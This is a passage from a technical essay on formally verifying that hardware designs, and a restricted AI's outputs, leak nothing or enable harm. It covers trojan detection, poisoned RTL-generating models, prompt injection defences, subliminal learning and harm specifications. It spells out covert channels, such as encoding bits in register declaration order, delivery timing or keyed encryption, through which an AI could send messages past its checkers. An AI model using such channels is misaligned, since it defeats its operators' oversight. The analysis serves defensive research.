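2. The payload changes only registers or outputs that the inputs can never affect. The property does not cover these, but a simple program can list every signal that the property leaves out, and an engineer can inspect the list.
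3. The payload changes no register and no output. In that case, it has no security-critical effect visible in the RTL.

The second case does occur. One Trust-Hub trojan counts encryptions and then drains the battery, using circuitry that the chip's inputs don't reach.

Duque Antón and colleagues split the property into steps to keep the proofs small. Each step assumes that one layer of signals matches and proves that the next layer matches one cycle later. They proved that the full property holds exactly when every step holds. The number of steps depends on how many layers the design has, not on how long the trojan waits, so waiting longer does not help a trojan avoid detection.

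The evaluation covered all the accelerators on Trust-Hub except three whose triggers depend only on current inputs. The method detected all 28 trojans. The first step exposed 23, later steps exposed four, and the list of uncovered signals exposed one. Each step took one to three seconds. The method also proved the designs without trojans free of this type of trojan. It raised two false alarms on the RSA designs and none on the AES designs.

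Of the 28 trojans, 18 leak information through power consumption, leakage current or radio signals. RTL does not describe these physical effects, but it does include the circuit that causes the leak. In one design, the trojan shifts key bits through a register to increase power consumption. The register's contents differ between the two copies, so the check fails.

The PIN lock shows how the three kinds of specification differ. Suppose "start" clears the lock's digit counter and its wrong-digit bit, and that the stored PIN is an input. Here are four behaviours that a designer might add, with the result of each check:

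| Added behaviour | Three functional assertions | "The PIN never reaches the spare pin" | Two copies with different histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens for any PIN after a certain series of guesses | caught | missed | caught |
| Sends the PIN to the spare pin after a certain series of guesses | missed | caught | caught |
| Always sends the PIN to the spare pin | missed | caught | missed |
| Refuses to open after three wrong guesses, as the customer asked | false alarm | accepted | false alarm |

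The two-copy check misses the third behaviour because the lock behaves the same way regardless of its history, so the copies agree. For the same reason, it misses a trojan that reacts only to the current input.

The last row shows a more fundamental problem. A counter that changes the lock's behaviour after three wrong guesses has the same structure as a trojan's trigger and payload. An engineer cannot tell the two apart from the circuit alone, because the only difference is whether somebody asked for the counter. When the check reports such a counter, the engineer has to decide whether it is legitimate and, if it is, add the assumption that the two copies' counters match. If the engineer mistakes a real trojan for a legitimate counter, that assumption can remove the trojan from the proof.

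### Designs that need a memory

A processor's behavior depends on its past far more than a PIN lock's does, since each instruction uses the results of earlier ones. *G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues) extends self-consistency to such designs by specifying which parts of the past may matter. For the PIN lock, that would be the number of wrong guesses. Two locks with the same number of wrong guesses must respond identically to the same next guess, whatever else has happened to them, so a trojan that acts on its own separate record would violate the property.

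G-QED was tested on 44 accelerators and processor cores. In an industrial case study, it found every bug that the company's usual process had found and some that it had missed, and it cut the work from 370 person-days to 21. These tests were for bugs, not trojans, and the tool explores only a limited number of cycles after reset, so it could miss a trojan that activates later. Letting the copies of the design start in arbitrary states would remove that limit, but for a processor, impossible states would again have to be excluded.

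Recent research on processor trojans has returned to functional properties and automated much of the work of writing them. *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification and Automation* (Chuah, Appold and Leinmüller, 2026) combines properties about what a processor should do with properties about how its signals are connected. Its set of properties is complete for one target, the program counter, and detects any trojan that modifies the counter, wherever the trojan sits in the processor. A model checker fully proved all the properties in under 24 hours.

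*Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification* (Appold, 2026), a talk about the same project, adds a generic model of a trojan. A formal tool uses the model to prove that the properties detect every trojan that modifies the program counter. This proof is better evidence than a benchmark score because it does not depend on which trojans researchers have thought of. Detecting a trojan that leaks a key without changing the program counter would require further properties.

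### When an AI is the vendor

An AI that writes RTL is in much the same position as an outside vendor, a comparison Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) make in *RTLGuard*. Chip companies may not want to send confidential designs to a cloud service, and they have little clean RTL to train their own models on. Some therefore use a small model that someone else fine-tuned, without knowing what it was trained on.

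Whoever fine-tuned the model may have included poisoned examples that make it write normal RTL until a prompt contains certain content, and then write a trojan or other insecure code. The attack can have two triggers, one in the prompt and one in the chip. Rezakhani and colleagues warn that the resulting RTL often looks plausible enough to pass simulation and human review.

Rezakhani and colleagues train a small "teacher" model on trusted examples, then adjust the suspect model so that its outputs and internal representations on those examples resemble the teacher's. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or having the poisoned data. They report that attacks succeeded much less often afterwards, while the generated RTL remained functionally correct. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes a defence that works while the model is writing, but leaves for future work the case in which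 an attacker hides the trigger among the functional requirements in the prompt.

These defences make a model less likely to write a trojan, but they don't prove that any particular design is free of one. They also assume that an outsider planted the behaviour. An AI that wanted to insert a trojan for its own reasons wouldn't need a trigger in the prompt, and training it to imitate a small teacher on ordinary examples might not change what it does in the rare cases where it would insert one.

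For a restricted AI, it therefore makes more sense to check each design. When a company buys a block, the vendor may refuse to disclose how it works or to rebuild it to make a proof easier, but the people running an AI can demand the full RTL and a complete set of properties, and send the design back until every proof succeeds. They can also require a list of every register that may carry information from one job to the next. If the design stores any other information between jobs that affects its behaviour, the two-copy check should fail.

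For an encryption block, verifiers could add a property that fixes the value of every output in every cycle, which would also rule out a trojan that always sends the key to an output. Detecting a constant leak through power consumption would need another check, such as Nahiyan and colleagues' rule about registers that the key reaches but that are not needed to compute the ciphertext. These checks are feasible for a block with one fixed job. For a whole processor, the complete property set from 2026 covers only trojans that modify the program counter.

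## Whether a restricted AI's output can be proved to leak nothing

A chip design from a restricted AI can leak in two ways. The finished chip might reveal its user's secrets, or the design file might carry a message from the AI to someone outside. The hardware checks apply directly to the first kind of leak, with their usual limits, because they work the same way whoever wrote the RTL.

These checks don't stop the AI from sending a message of its own. Suppose the AI adds a register that always holds the same 64-bit number and connects it to a spare output. In a two-copy comparison, both copies output that number whatever PIN they store, so the addition passes. Yet the AI could have chosen the number to encode a message. The comparison misses this because it only covers runs of one design, and the AI sends the message by choosing which design to deliver.

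To rule out such messages with noninterference, we would have to treat the AI itself as the circuit. Its public input is the specification q, its secret input k is everything it knows, and the observer sees the delivered file:

```
for all q, k, k′:   AI(q, k) = AI(q, k′)
```

An AI that satisfies this formula delivers the same file whatever it knows. People use AI because its knowledge affects the result, so almost no useful system satisfies the formula. The exception is when only one file can meet the specification, because the AI's knowledge then affects only whether it finds that file and how fast.

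### How much a choice can carry

If N different files meet the specification, the AI and a receiver can agree on a list that assigns a message to each file, and the AI can deliver the file for the message it wants to send. This carries up to log₂ N bits, and no code can carry more in one delivery because the receiver has only N files to tell apart. The fixed-time PIN checker has 24 possible digit orders, which can carry about 4.6 bits.

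A proof attached to the file doesn't reduce N. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems supply a machine-checkable proof that each answer meets its specification, but all N files meet the specification. The proof can also leak more information, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI can choose among them. The operators should therefore check the proof but not release it.

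If an RTL file declares 64 registers, the AI can put the declarations in any of 64! orders (about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹) without changing the circuit. Its choice of order can therefore encode about 296 bits, which is enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key.

A small trusted program can easily close this channel by sorting the declarations alphabetically after the AI has finished, which turns all 64! possible files into the same file. If the AI also chooses the names, the program has to rename the registers too, because 64 names of eight random letters can carry about 2,400 bits. It could, for instance, number them in the order that a fixed walk through the circuit reaches them. It also has to delete comments, standardise spacing, and pick one of "a & b" and "b & a" wherever the order of the inputs doesn't matter, since each such pair it overlooks can leak another bit.

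Even if only one file is acceptable, the AI can leak information by choosing when to deliver it. A receiver who learns the minute of delivery within a day can get 10.5 bits. The operators can prevent this by releasing all files at a fixed time, much as the fixed-time lock always answers in cycle 4. The AI can also leak one bit by pretending to have failed, which is much harder to prevent.

### Dalrymple's remedies

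Dalrymple, whose 2024 thesis founded ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, suggested a series of remedies in an online discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post about restricting an untrusted AI driver with simple code that people can verify. The remedies run from the easiest case to the hardest.

In the easiest case, the AI has to prove that its answer is both correct and unique. For some questions, uniqueness is already guaranteed. A number has only one list of prime factors in ascending order, so an AI that factors it has no choice of answer. For chip designs, one could ask for the smallest circuit that meets the specification, with ties broken by alphabetical order. That answer is also unique, but the proof has to rule out every smaller circuit, which is usually far harder than proving that one circuit is correct.

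If the acceptable answers differ only by a symmetry, such as the order in which a file lists things, a program can convert each answer into a standard representative, called a normal form, for example by sorting the registers. Logic without registers has a well-known normal form, the reduced ordered binary decision diagram. For a fixed input order, every function has exactly one such diagram, but the diagrams for multipliers grow exponentially with the number of bits. Normal forms also discard differences the customer may want. If the AI's contribution is an unusually fast adder, converting all adders to one standard design removes its speed along with any hidden message.

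When no workable normal form exists, Dalrymple would keep the answer inside the box and let users only query it. Users would have to prove that each query gives the same result for all equivalent answers. For the 24 PIN checkers, they could ask "Is 4219 correct?", because all 24 give the same verdict, but not "Which digit do you compare first?" This suits somebody who wants a service, such as a controller that returns the next action, but not a company that wants to manufacture the chip.

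Dalrymple expects most real problems to have many acceptable answers that behave differently. He would then try to prove an upper limit on the number of different behaviours the specification allows, which would also limit how many bits the AI could send through its choice of answer. He suggested that a channel of about 2 bits a day might be acceptable.

The PIN lock shows how far an ordinary specification can be from that target. Its three assertions let the verdict arrive in any of four cycles, and the cycle may depend on both PINs. There are 100 million pairs of typed and stored PINs, and the choice of cycle for each pair can carry two bits, so the specification leaves open at least 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. A real lock is far too small to contain that much, so the size of the design would set the practical limit. Adding the assertion that "done" rises exactly four cycles after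 "start" leaves one behaviour on these two outputs. The same looseness causes the refinement problem and gives an AI room for a message, so closing the specification helps with both.

Whether a cap of 2 bits a day is low enough depends on what the AI might send. At that rate, a 128-bit key takes 64 days to send, and a terabyte of model weights takes about 11 billion years. A signal that means "now" needs only one bit, half the daily allowance. The cap therefore protects very well against the theft of large files, but hardly at all against a short message that the receiver is waiting for.

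Dalrymple's remedy for specifications with too much freedom is entropy regularisation, in which the system picks an answer at random from the correct ones, using certified randomness. He would train the AI to sample this way with GFlowNets, a type of neural network that learns to produce each possible answer with a prescribed probability. The aim is then to bound how far the actual choices deviate from a neutral average of all correct behaviours. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses the distance between two probability distributions in bits. For the 24 digit orders:

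| How the digit order is chosen | Divergence from a uniform choice |
|---|---|
| A fair 24-sided die decides | 0 bits |
| The AI picks the half of the list, and a die decides within it | 1 bit |
| The AI decides | 4.6 bits |

The table is simple because somebody can write down all 24 orders. Nobody can list all correct designs for a processor, and an AI that supplies the list can bias it. Dalrymple said he had not worked out all the details.

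### Two objections

One participant in the discussion expected that removing the last of the leak would take too much computation. The computation such methods need typically includes a factor like log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining leak, and this factor grows without limit as ε approaches zero. He guessed that the leak could be kept below about a bit per sentence, so a text of 1,000 sentences might still leak up to 1,000 bits. That would rule out smuggling a gigabyte but not a short message. Judging by that factor alone, though, reducing the leak from half a bit to a thousandth of a bit would take only about ten times as much computation. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a sampler for chip designs that achieves such a low leak rate.

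If the AI shares a secret key with a system outside, it can send that system a hidden message that a checker without the key can't detect. The AI can encrypt its 296 bits before it converts them into an order of declarations, and the result looks like any other arbitrary order. Cryptographers call steganography, which is hiding messages in innocent communication, secure if no efficient test can distinguish messages that hide something from messages that don't. Another participant argued that a hidden message is useful only if a system outside can recognise and interpret it, and that a checker could then recognise it as well. This is right for simple codes, such as a message spelled out in the first letters of the register names, but not for messages encrypted with a shared key.

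The objection leaves open how the AI and the receiver would come to share a key or a code. If the AI has never communicated with anyone, it can't have agreed on one. But two copies of the same model could derive the same key from something they know and their operators don't. Experiments since 2025 also suggest that related models may not need an agreement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

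In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every output that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), these students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud's team found that misaligned behaviour could also spread through number sequences, even after they filtered out numbers with negative associations.

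*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from the original work that gives the effect a mathematical basis. If the teacher and the student started from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. The student needs no codebook because its internal structure is nearly the same as the teacher's. The theorem covers only a single small step, and real training takes many, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will show up.

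van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Each teacher produced 30,000 continuations of up to ten numbers, of which 10,000 went into training. The effect appeared again, and it also worked for politicians and, more weakly, when the teacher continued chess openings instead of number sequences. In the most extreme case, the share of answers that named a certain politician rose from 0.06% to about 78%. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

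In one experiment, they reduced N by restricting the teacher from three-digit numbers to single digits. They expected a weaker effect, but it became stronger for nearly every animal. This doesn't count against limiting N, because log₂ N is only an upper limit on what an output can carry. The restriction lowers the capacity of ten numbers from about 100 bits to 33, but 10,000 such outputs still have room for over 300,000 bits, and a preference for pandas presumably needs far less. A cap would have to be much tighter to block such a trait, as a budget of 2 bits a day would be.

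Gisler and colleagues tested whether fixing the meaning of the text closes the channel. Their teacher models had to paraphrase given sentences faithfully, and a second model discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original. Training on the paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. Of the other three animals, two showed small effects and one showed no statistically significant effect. Fixing the meaning is a kind of normal form, but it leaves the wording free, and the wording was enough to pass on a preference.

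Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. One student, trained under instructions that called it ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions called it Qwen. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of three models, Ministral 8B.

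The receiving model usually has to be closely related to the sending model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes transfer across architectures through ordinary language.

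All these teachers passed on their traits without trying to, and the traits were mostly harmless, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well an AI could hide a deliberate message. They are better evidence that inspecting content does not close a channel. They also add a receiver that chip engineers have not had to consider, a model trained on the output. If a company trains its next model on thousands of accepted designs, that model observes the design files, and a proof that every one of those chips is secure doesn't limit what the model learns from the files.

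Egan and colleagues offer a defence that doesn't require knowing the trait:

1. Let the same teacher generate several datasets on different tasks.
2. Train a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset, and record how its weights change.
3. Look for a direction in which all the changes agree. The skills that each task teaches vary between datasets, while a trait that the teacher puts into everything hardly varies.
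4. Exaggerate that direction in a model and see how it behaves. If it begins to mention owls in unrelated answers, the trait is a love of owls, and the engineers can remove the direction.

In their experiments, this method recovered animal preferences without labels and removed them with almost no loss in task performance. It relies on the trait being consistent across datasets. They argue that an inconsistent trait is not much of a threat because the student would not inherit it reliably. That is reasonable for accidental traits, but an AI that wanted to send a message could put a different piece of it into each dataset, and the message would only have to arrive once.

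### Tracking what an AI agent reads

Some secrets reach an AI through the documents it works on rather than its training. To track these secrets, security researchers have adapted the methods for tracking information in chips. Their main concern has been prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent reads and obeys them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When data is combined, FIDES combines the labels too. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dana another, only Ben and Cem may read a text based on both. Nobody knows how to trace information precisely through a language model, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of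 everything in its context. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending an email, a simple program checks the labels against a policy.

This causes the same over-tainting that ruined ordinary processors under gate-level tracking. As soon as the agent reads one email from a stranger, all its later output counts as untrusted, and it may no longer send anything. FIDES therefore hides such data from the main model. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the agent works like this:

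1. The main model requests the emails, and receives only the name of a variable that contains them.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no access to any tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable.
3. It sends the contents of that variable to the colleague without having seen them.

An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient. The main model sometimes needs information about the hidden data to choose its next action. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may accept that answer because it limits the stranger's influence to one bit, which applies Dalrymple's cap to a single step.

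Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive to enforce, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. They settled for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, under which secret data may not flow directly into a public place but may influence which tools the agent uses and in what order. An agent that checks the weather before the news if a secret bit is 1, and after it if the bit is 0, satisfies explicit secrecy but still reveals the bit.

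CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, then runs the program while tracking where each value came from and who may receive it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't taint an assignment in a branch that never runs. CaMeL therefore misses implicit flows that gate-level tracking would catch. The paper also notes that the formal guarantee for FIDES covers one agent loop with a fixed control structure.

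Flow control also costs usefulness. Several groups have measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with prompt injections. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that commits to a complete plan before it reads any outside data. With flow control on, no attack succeeded on the standard benchmark, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the FIDES policy with a looser one based on where data came from:

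| Study | Configuration | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Girrens and Wang | flow control off | 53.0% |
| Girrens and Wang | flow control on | 29.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES policy | 33.2% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | looser policy based on the data's origin | 62.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | the benchmark's own defence, which limits the agent to a list of tools chosen in advance | 83.7% |

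The two studies used different agents, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Girrens and Wang explain that the policy mostly rejects plans that use outside data in an important action, and that many legitimate tasks require such plans. Paying an invoice, for example, means taking the amount from a document somebody else wrote.

The losses depend on the design. Costa and colleagues reported that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same strict checks, and 16% more with a stronger reasoning model. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), flow control reduced an agent's requests for human approval by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with the same share of tasks completed. The benefits are now harder to measure because, according to *APPA* (2026), frontier models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without any defence.

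A restricted AI would avoid most of these problems, since it works from a specification and doesn't have to read strangers' emails. If it works for two competing companies, its operators can start a fresh copy for each, with no memory of the other company. Neither copy receives the other company's files, so changing those files can't change its output, provided nobody has trained the model on them.

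But flow control for agents does not address messages from the AI itself. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and that its contents are public. If we labelled the weights secret instead, every word the model produced would also be labelled secret, and the policy would block all of it. The earlier formula has the same problem, since an AI can satisfy it only by ignoring what it knows.

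### Leaving data out of training

A simpler approach is to keep the secret out of the model. If a document is in neither the training data nor the prompt, changing the document cannot change the output. This property is noninterference, and here it can be established without analyzing the model.

It is also all we want for a random secret. If a company generates a master key with dice after the model's training has finished, nothing the model has read is related to the key, so the AI can only guess it.

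For most other facts, the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. Suppose the developers delete every document that contains a certain man's PIN but keep a page with his date of birth. Noninterference holds, because changing the PIN and nothing else would not change the model's output. But if the man chose his birthday as his PIN, as many people do, the model can work it out from the remaining page. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left such inferences outside their definition.

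Developers could try to make a restricted AI safe by never showing it text about people, computer networks or the company that runs it. But the AI would still need specifications to work on, and these contain many clues. The specification of a PIN lock implies that somebody has something to protect and that somebody else may try to get at it. A debug port implies engineers who test the chip from outside. We can measure how much a model infers from such clues by questioning it, but a proof that it never saw the omitted documents doesn't limit how much it can infer.

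The subliminal learning results also show that developers can't rely on filtering by subject when the training data comes from other models. A dataset of number sequences contains nothing about owls, so a filter for owls would leave it untouched. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This works only for traits that somebody thinks to test for or that a method like Egan and colleagues' reveals.

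Leaving data out also cannot stop the AI from telling its successors about dispositions it develops during its own training, because there is no document to delete. Limiting the number of acceptable outputs to N still caps the message at log₂ N bits, wherever its contents came from.

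## Whether a restricted AI's output can be proved to enable nothing harmful

A lock design can pass every check so far and carry no hidden message from the AI, and somebody can still use the lock to shut a person in a room. To prove that the design enables nothing harmful, we would need to prove something about everybody who might use it:

```
leaks nothing:            for every pair of runs of the design, ...
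enables nothing harmful:  for every reader, everything they already know,
                          every other output they can obtain,
                          and everything they might then do, ...
```

The RTL determines every run of a hardware design, but whether an AI's output causes harm depends on the world as well as the output, including what its readers know and do.

### An asset, an observer and a model of behaviour

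The hardware proofs needed a named asset, a defined observer and a fixed model of how the system behaves. A proof that a restricted AI's output enables nothing harmful would have at best a partial counterpart to each.

The debug-port property protects a register called key_reg, which appears in the design file. A proof that an output enables no harm would have to protect people's health, money and freedom, which don't appear in any design file. In a narrow field, somebody can specify a substitute for these. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the specification for a medical research AI could limit how strongly the molecules it finds may cause disease. Nobody has a similar measure for a general-purpose chip or a page of text.

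An engineer who isn't sure what a hardware attacker can see may assume that they see more, because a proof against an observer who sees both "done" and "ok" also covers one who sees only "done". For harm, no single assumption about a reader's knowledge covers the other cases in this way. A reader who already knows how to make a poison gains nothing from a page about it, and a reader who knows no chemistry can't use it. The page enables harm when a reader lacks only the information on it. Every output looks harmless if we assume that readers know everything or that they know nothing, so a proof would have to cover the states of knowledge in between.

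In hardware verification, the RTL is the fixed model, and the model checker covers every possible value of unknown inputs such as the typed PIN. If we likewise let people in the model do anything, no output can be proved safe, because someone could use the lock as a weapon. We therefore have to restrict what people can do in the model, and the proof applies only if real people act within those limits.

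### Side knowledge

Privacy researchers faced the problem of what readers already know long before AI safety researchers did. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that no useful database can meet this standard, a result Dwork obtained with Moni Naor.

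Her example is a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose that a woman named Terry Gross considers her height private, and that somebody knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone tells them little, but with the database they can work out her exact height, even if she isn't in it.

The proof constructs such side knowledge for any useful release. Suppose the database answers a question with four digits that nobody could have predicted, 3062, and the harmful fact is that somebody's PIN is 4719. Add the two numbers digit by digit and drop the carries:

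```
PIN                 4 7 1 9
published answer    3 0 6 2
side knowledge      7 7 7 1
```

Someone who has only 7771 or only 3062 knows nothing about the PIN, because either number alone is consistent with every PIN. Someone who has both can subtract 3062 from 7771 digit by digit, modulo 10, and get the PIN, 4719. The main condition of Dwork's theorem is that the published answers are unpredictable enough to mask the harmful fact. The theorem doesn't apply to a database that publishes nothing or only random noise, but such a database is useless.

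The same construction works for a chip design, as long as the reader couldn't have predicted the file. Some other text will always produce harmful instructions when combined with it, so no proof can cover all possible side knowledge. This isn't much of a practical threat, because whoever prepared the 7771 already knew the PIN and could have passed it on directly. The height example is more worrying, because two ordinary facts combine without anybody having planned it.

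*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) does not treat the height example as a breach. It exempts anything an analyst could predict without the database by knowing the true distribution of the population, and the average height of Lithuanian women is that kind of general fact. The rule is sensible for privacy, where the secret is whatever distinguishes one person from the rest. It doesn't carry over to harm, because the recipe for a poison follows from general facts about chemistry, and those are the facts we would want to hold back.

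Dwork's response was to stop promising that nothing bad will come out, and to limit instead how much a person's participation adds to the risk. A randomised program K that answers questions about a database has ε-differential privacy if:

```
Pr[K(D1) in S]  ≤  exp(ε) × Pr[K(D2) in S]
```

D1 and D2 are any two databases that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of answers. With ε = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 10.5% more likely because one person took part. Someone may still learn Gross's height, but not because her record was in the database. With ε = 0, the formula is noninterference for a randomised program, so the formula expresses a two-run property with some tolerance.

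For an AI's output, the equivalent comparison would be between the world with the design and the world without it, and we would require that no bad outcome become much likelier. Dwork can bound the ratio of probabilities because K is a short program and she chooses the noise it adds, but nobody can calculate that ratio for the world. Noise is also much less of a problem for statistics than for chip designs. One person changes the count of people with an illness by at most 1, so a little noise hides them and leaves the count useful, but a chip with a few gates changed at random usually doesn't work.

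### Limiting harmful information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a limit on harmful information directly, for a language model that answers questions. Somebody first has to supply a harmful question, the set A of answers that would be dangerous to know, and a collection of possible adversaries. Each adversary is described only by how likely they consider each answer beforehand. The leak from an exchange h with the model is:

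```
leak  =  average over h of:  sum over a in A of  p(a|h) × log( p(a|h) / p(a) )
```

Here p(a) is the adversary's probability for answer a before the exchange, and p(a|h) is the probability afterwards. Only dangerous answers count toward the leak, so it does not increase when an adversary becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer. A system meets the limit ε for k questions if the leak is at most ε for every adversary in the collection and every choice of k questions.

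If an adversary considers eight answers equally likely and the true one is dangerous, a reply that reveals it leaks log₂ 8, or 3 bits. With a limit of 0.03 bits per question, one mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues propose would return the real reply 1% of the time and an empty reply otherwise, because 0.03 is 1% of 3. They prove that the system's usefulness falls by the same factor. Wherever the mechanism applies, honest users also get a real reply only 1% of the time.

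They also prove that a system that leaks at most ε per question leaks at most kε over k questions, plus terms for how much the replies depend on one another. Those terms are zero if the model's answers are deterministic. In the example, 100 questions bring the limit to 3 bits, enough to reveal the whole answer. Somebody who asks the same question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one real reply.

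Random refusal is a crude mechanism, but another of their theorems applies to every mechanism that meets the limit for a single question. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other quantities from a reply. The first is the difference between the honest user's beliefs about their question and the adversary's beliefs about the harmful one. The second is how much surer the reply makes the adversary of harmless answers. A system can therefore be useful to a baker while blocking a poisoner, but it has much more trouble helping a toxicologist, who wants to know the same things as the poisoner.

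Of the proposals for defining harm, this is the closest to a leakage limit for a chip. Like path verification, it depends on a list, so it does not cover harmful questions that nobody wrote down.

### Harm that takes many outputs

Checking noninterference means comparing two runs, and checking a limit of 2 bits leaked per PIN guess means comparing five. No fixed number of runs is enough when somebody can combine many outputs to cause harm. For example, a camera driver, a motor controller and a radio link are each harmless designs, but together they can steer a drone that follows somebody home, and another project might need 300 designs.

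Hardware theory has the same problem with a secret split into an unlimited number of shares. The pieces needed to cause harm may also come from other AIs, libraries and shops, where the checker never sees them. Glukhov and colleagues deal with this by fixing k, which works only if the operator can count one person's questions and that person can't get the rest answered elsewhere.

AI agents have a version of the same problem, because a series of actions can be unsafe even if each action passes its check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make tasks end safely. According to the survey, monitoring the agent while it runs is the only verification approach already in production use, and its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps.

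### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to show that nobody can ever specify harm completely. Let O be the truth about which outcomes are harmful and I the information in a specification. The central theorem states that the information the two share is always less than the total uncertainty about O:

```
I(O; I)  <  H(O)
```

The proof, which is only a sketch, assumes that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would fully determine O, which contradicts this premise. But the premise assumes the conclusion, because something external to a specification can still be fully captured by it. For example, whether a typed PIN is correct is a fact about the world that existed before anybody wrote an assertion, and the assertion "ok == (typed == stored)" captures it exactly.

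The inequality does hold for many specifications, for a simpler reason. If half the buyers of a lock are hospitals and half are smugglers, a specification that refers only to the circuit contains no information about which sales are harmful. Adding the buyer's identity would close that gap. This is a reason to include more of the world in the model, but it doesn't show that every such model must fall short.

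Young also proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where higher is better. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 designs, of which 100 are harmful:

| What the checker accepts | Harmful designs accepted | Harmless designs accepted | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 500 of the harmless designs | 0 | 500 | 0.23 |
| exactly the harmless designs | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| exactly the harmful designs | 100 | 0 | 1 |

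The second checker lets nothing harmful through despite its low ratio, while the last has a perfect ratio but lets through only harmful designs. This is possible because the ratio measures how well a checker separates harmful designs from harmless ones, not which group it accepts. A checker can be safe without a complete definition of harm if its rule is strict enough that no harmful design satisfies it, though it will also reject some harmless ones. Hardware engineers make the same tradeoff when they fix the exact cycle in which "done" rises.

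Young's argument about disagreement is stronger. If a doctor can either save one patient with severe injuries or treat five with moderate ones, people differ about which choice does less harm, and any formula has to favor one view. A checker could reject every output that any of several definitions counts as harmful, but in this case it would reject both choices.

### Modelling the world

Strict rules still have to refer to effects on people, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* tries to make this possible. In its framework, a world model describes how an AI's output affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that unacceptable effects can't happen in the model, or puts a limit on their probability. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it is uncertain, allow for more possibilities than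 actually exist.

The framework ranks each part on a scale. World models range from none at all, through a neural network that nobody can interpret, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from hand-written rules for a few limited properties to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want". The quality of the world model limits the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of holding in reality.

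*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice as a hard case. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. It could instead require that the AI not believe its advice to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. A third option is to measure something that usually accompanies harm, but an AI that is good at optimising may find harmful advice that the measure doesn't detect.

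*Provably safe systems* describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. To prevent this, it proposes requiring proofs at every stage. AIs would release only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines and drones would operate only with proofs of safety. The paper doesn't define safety for humans. It leaves requirements such as not driving humanity extinct for later and starts with ones it presents as easy to write, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

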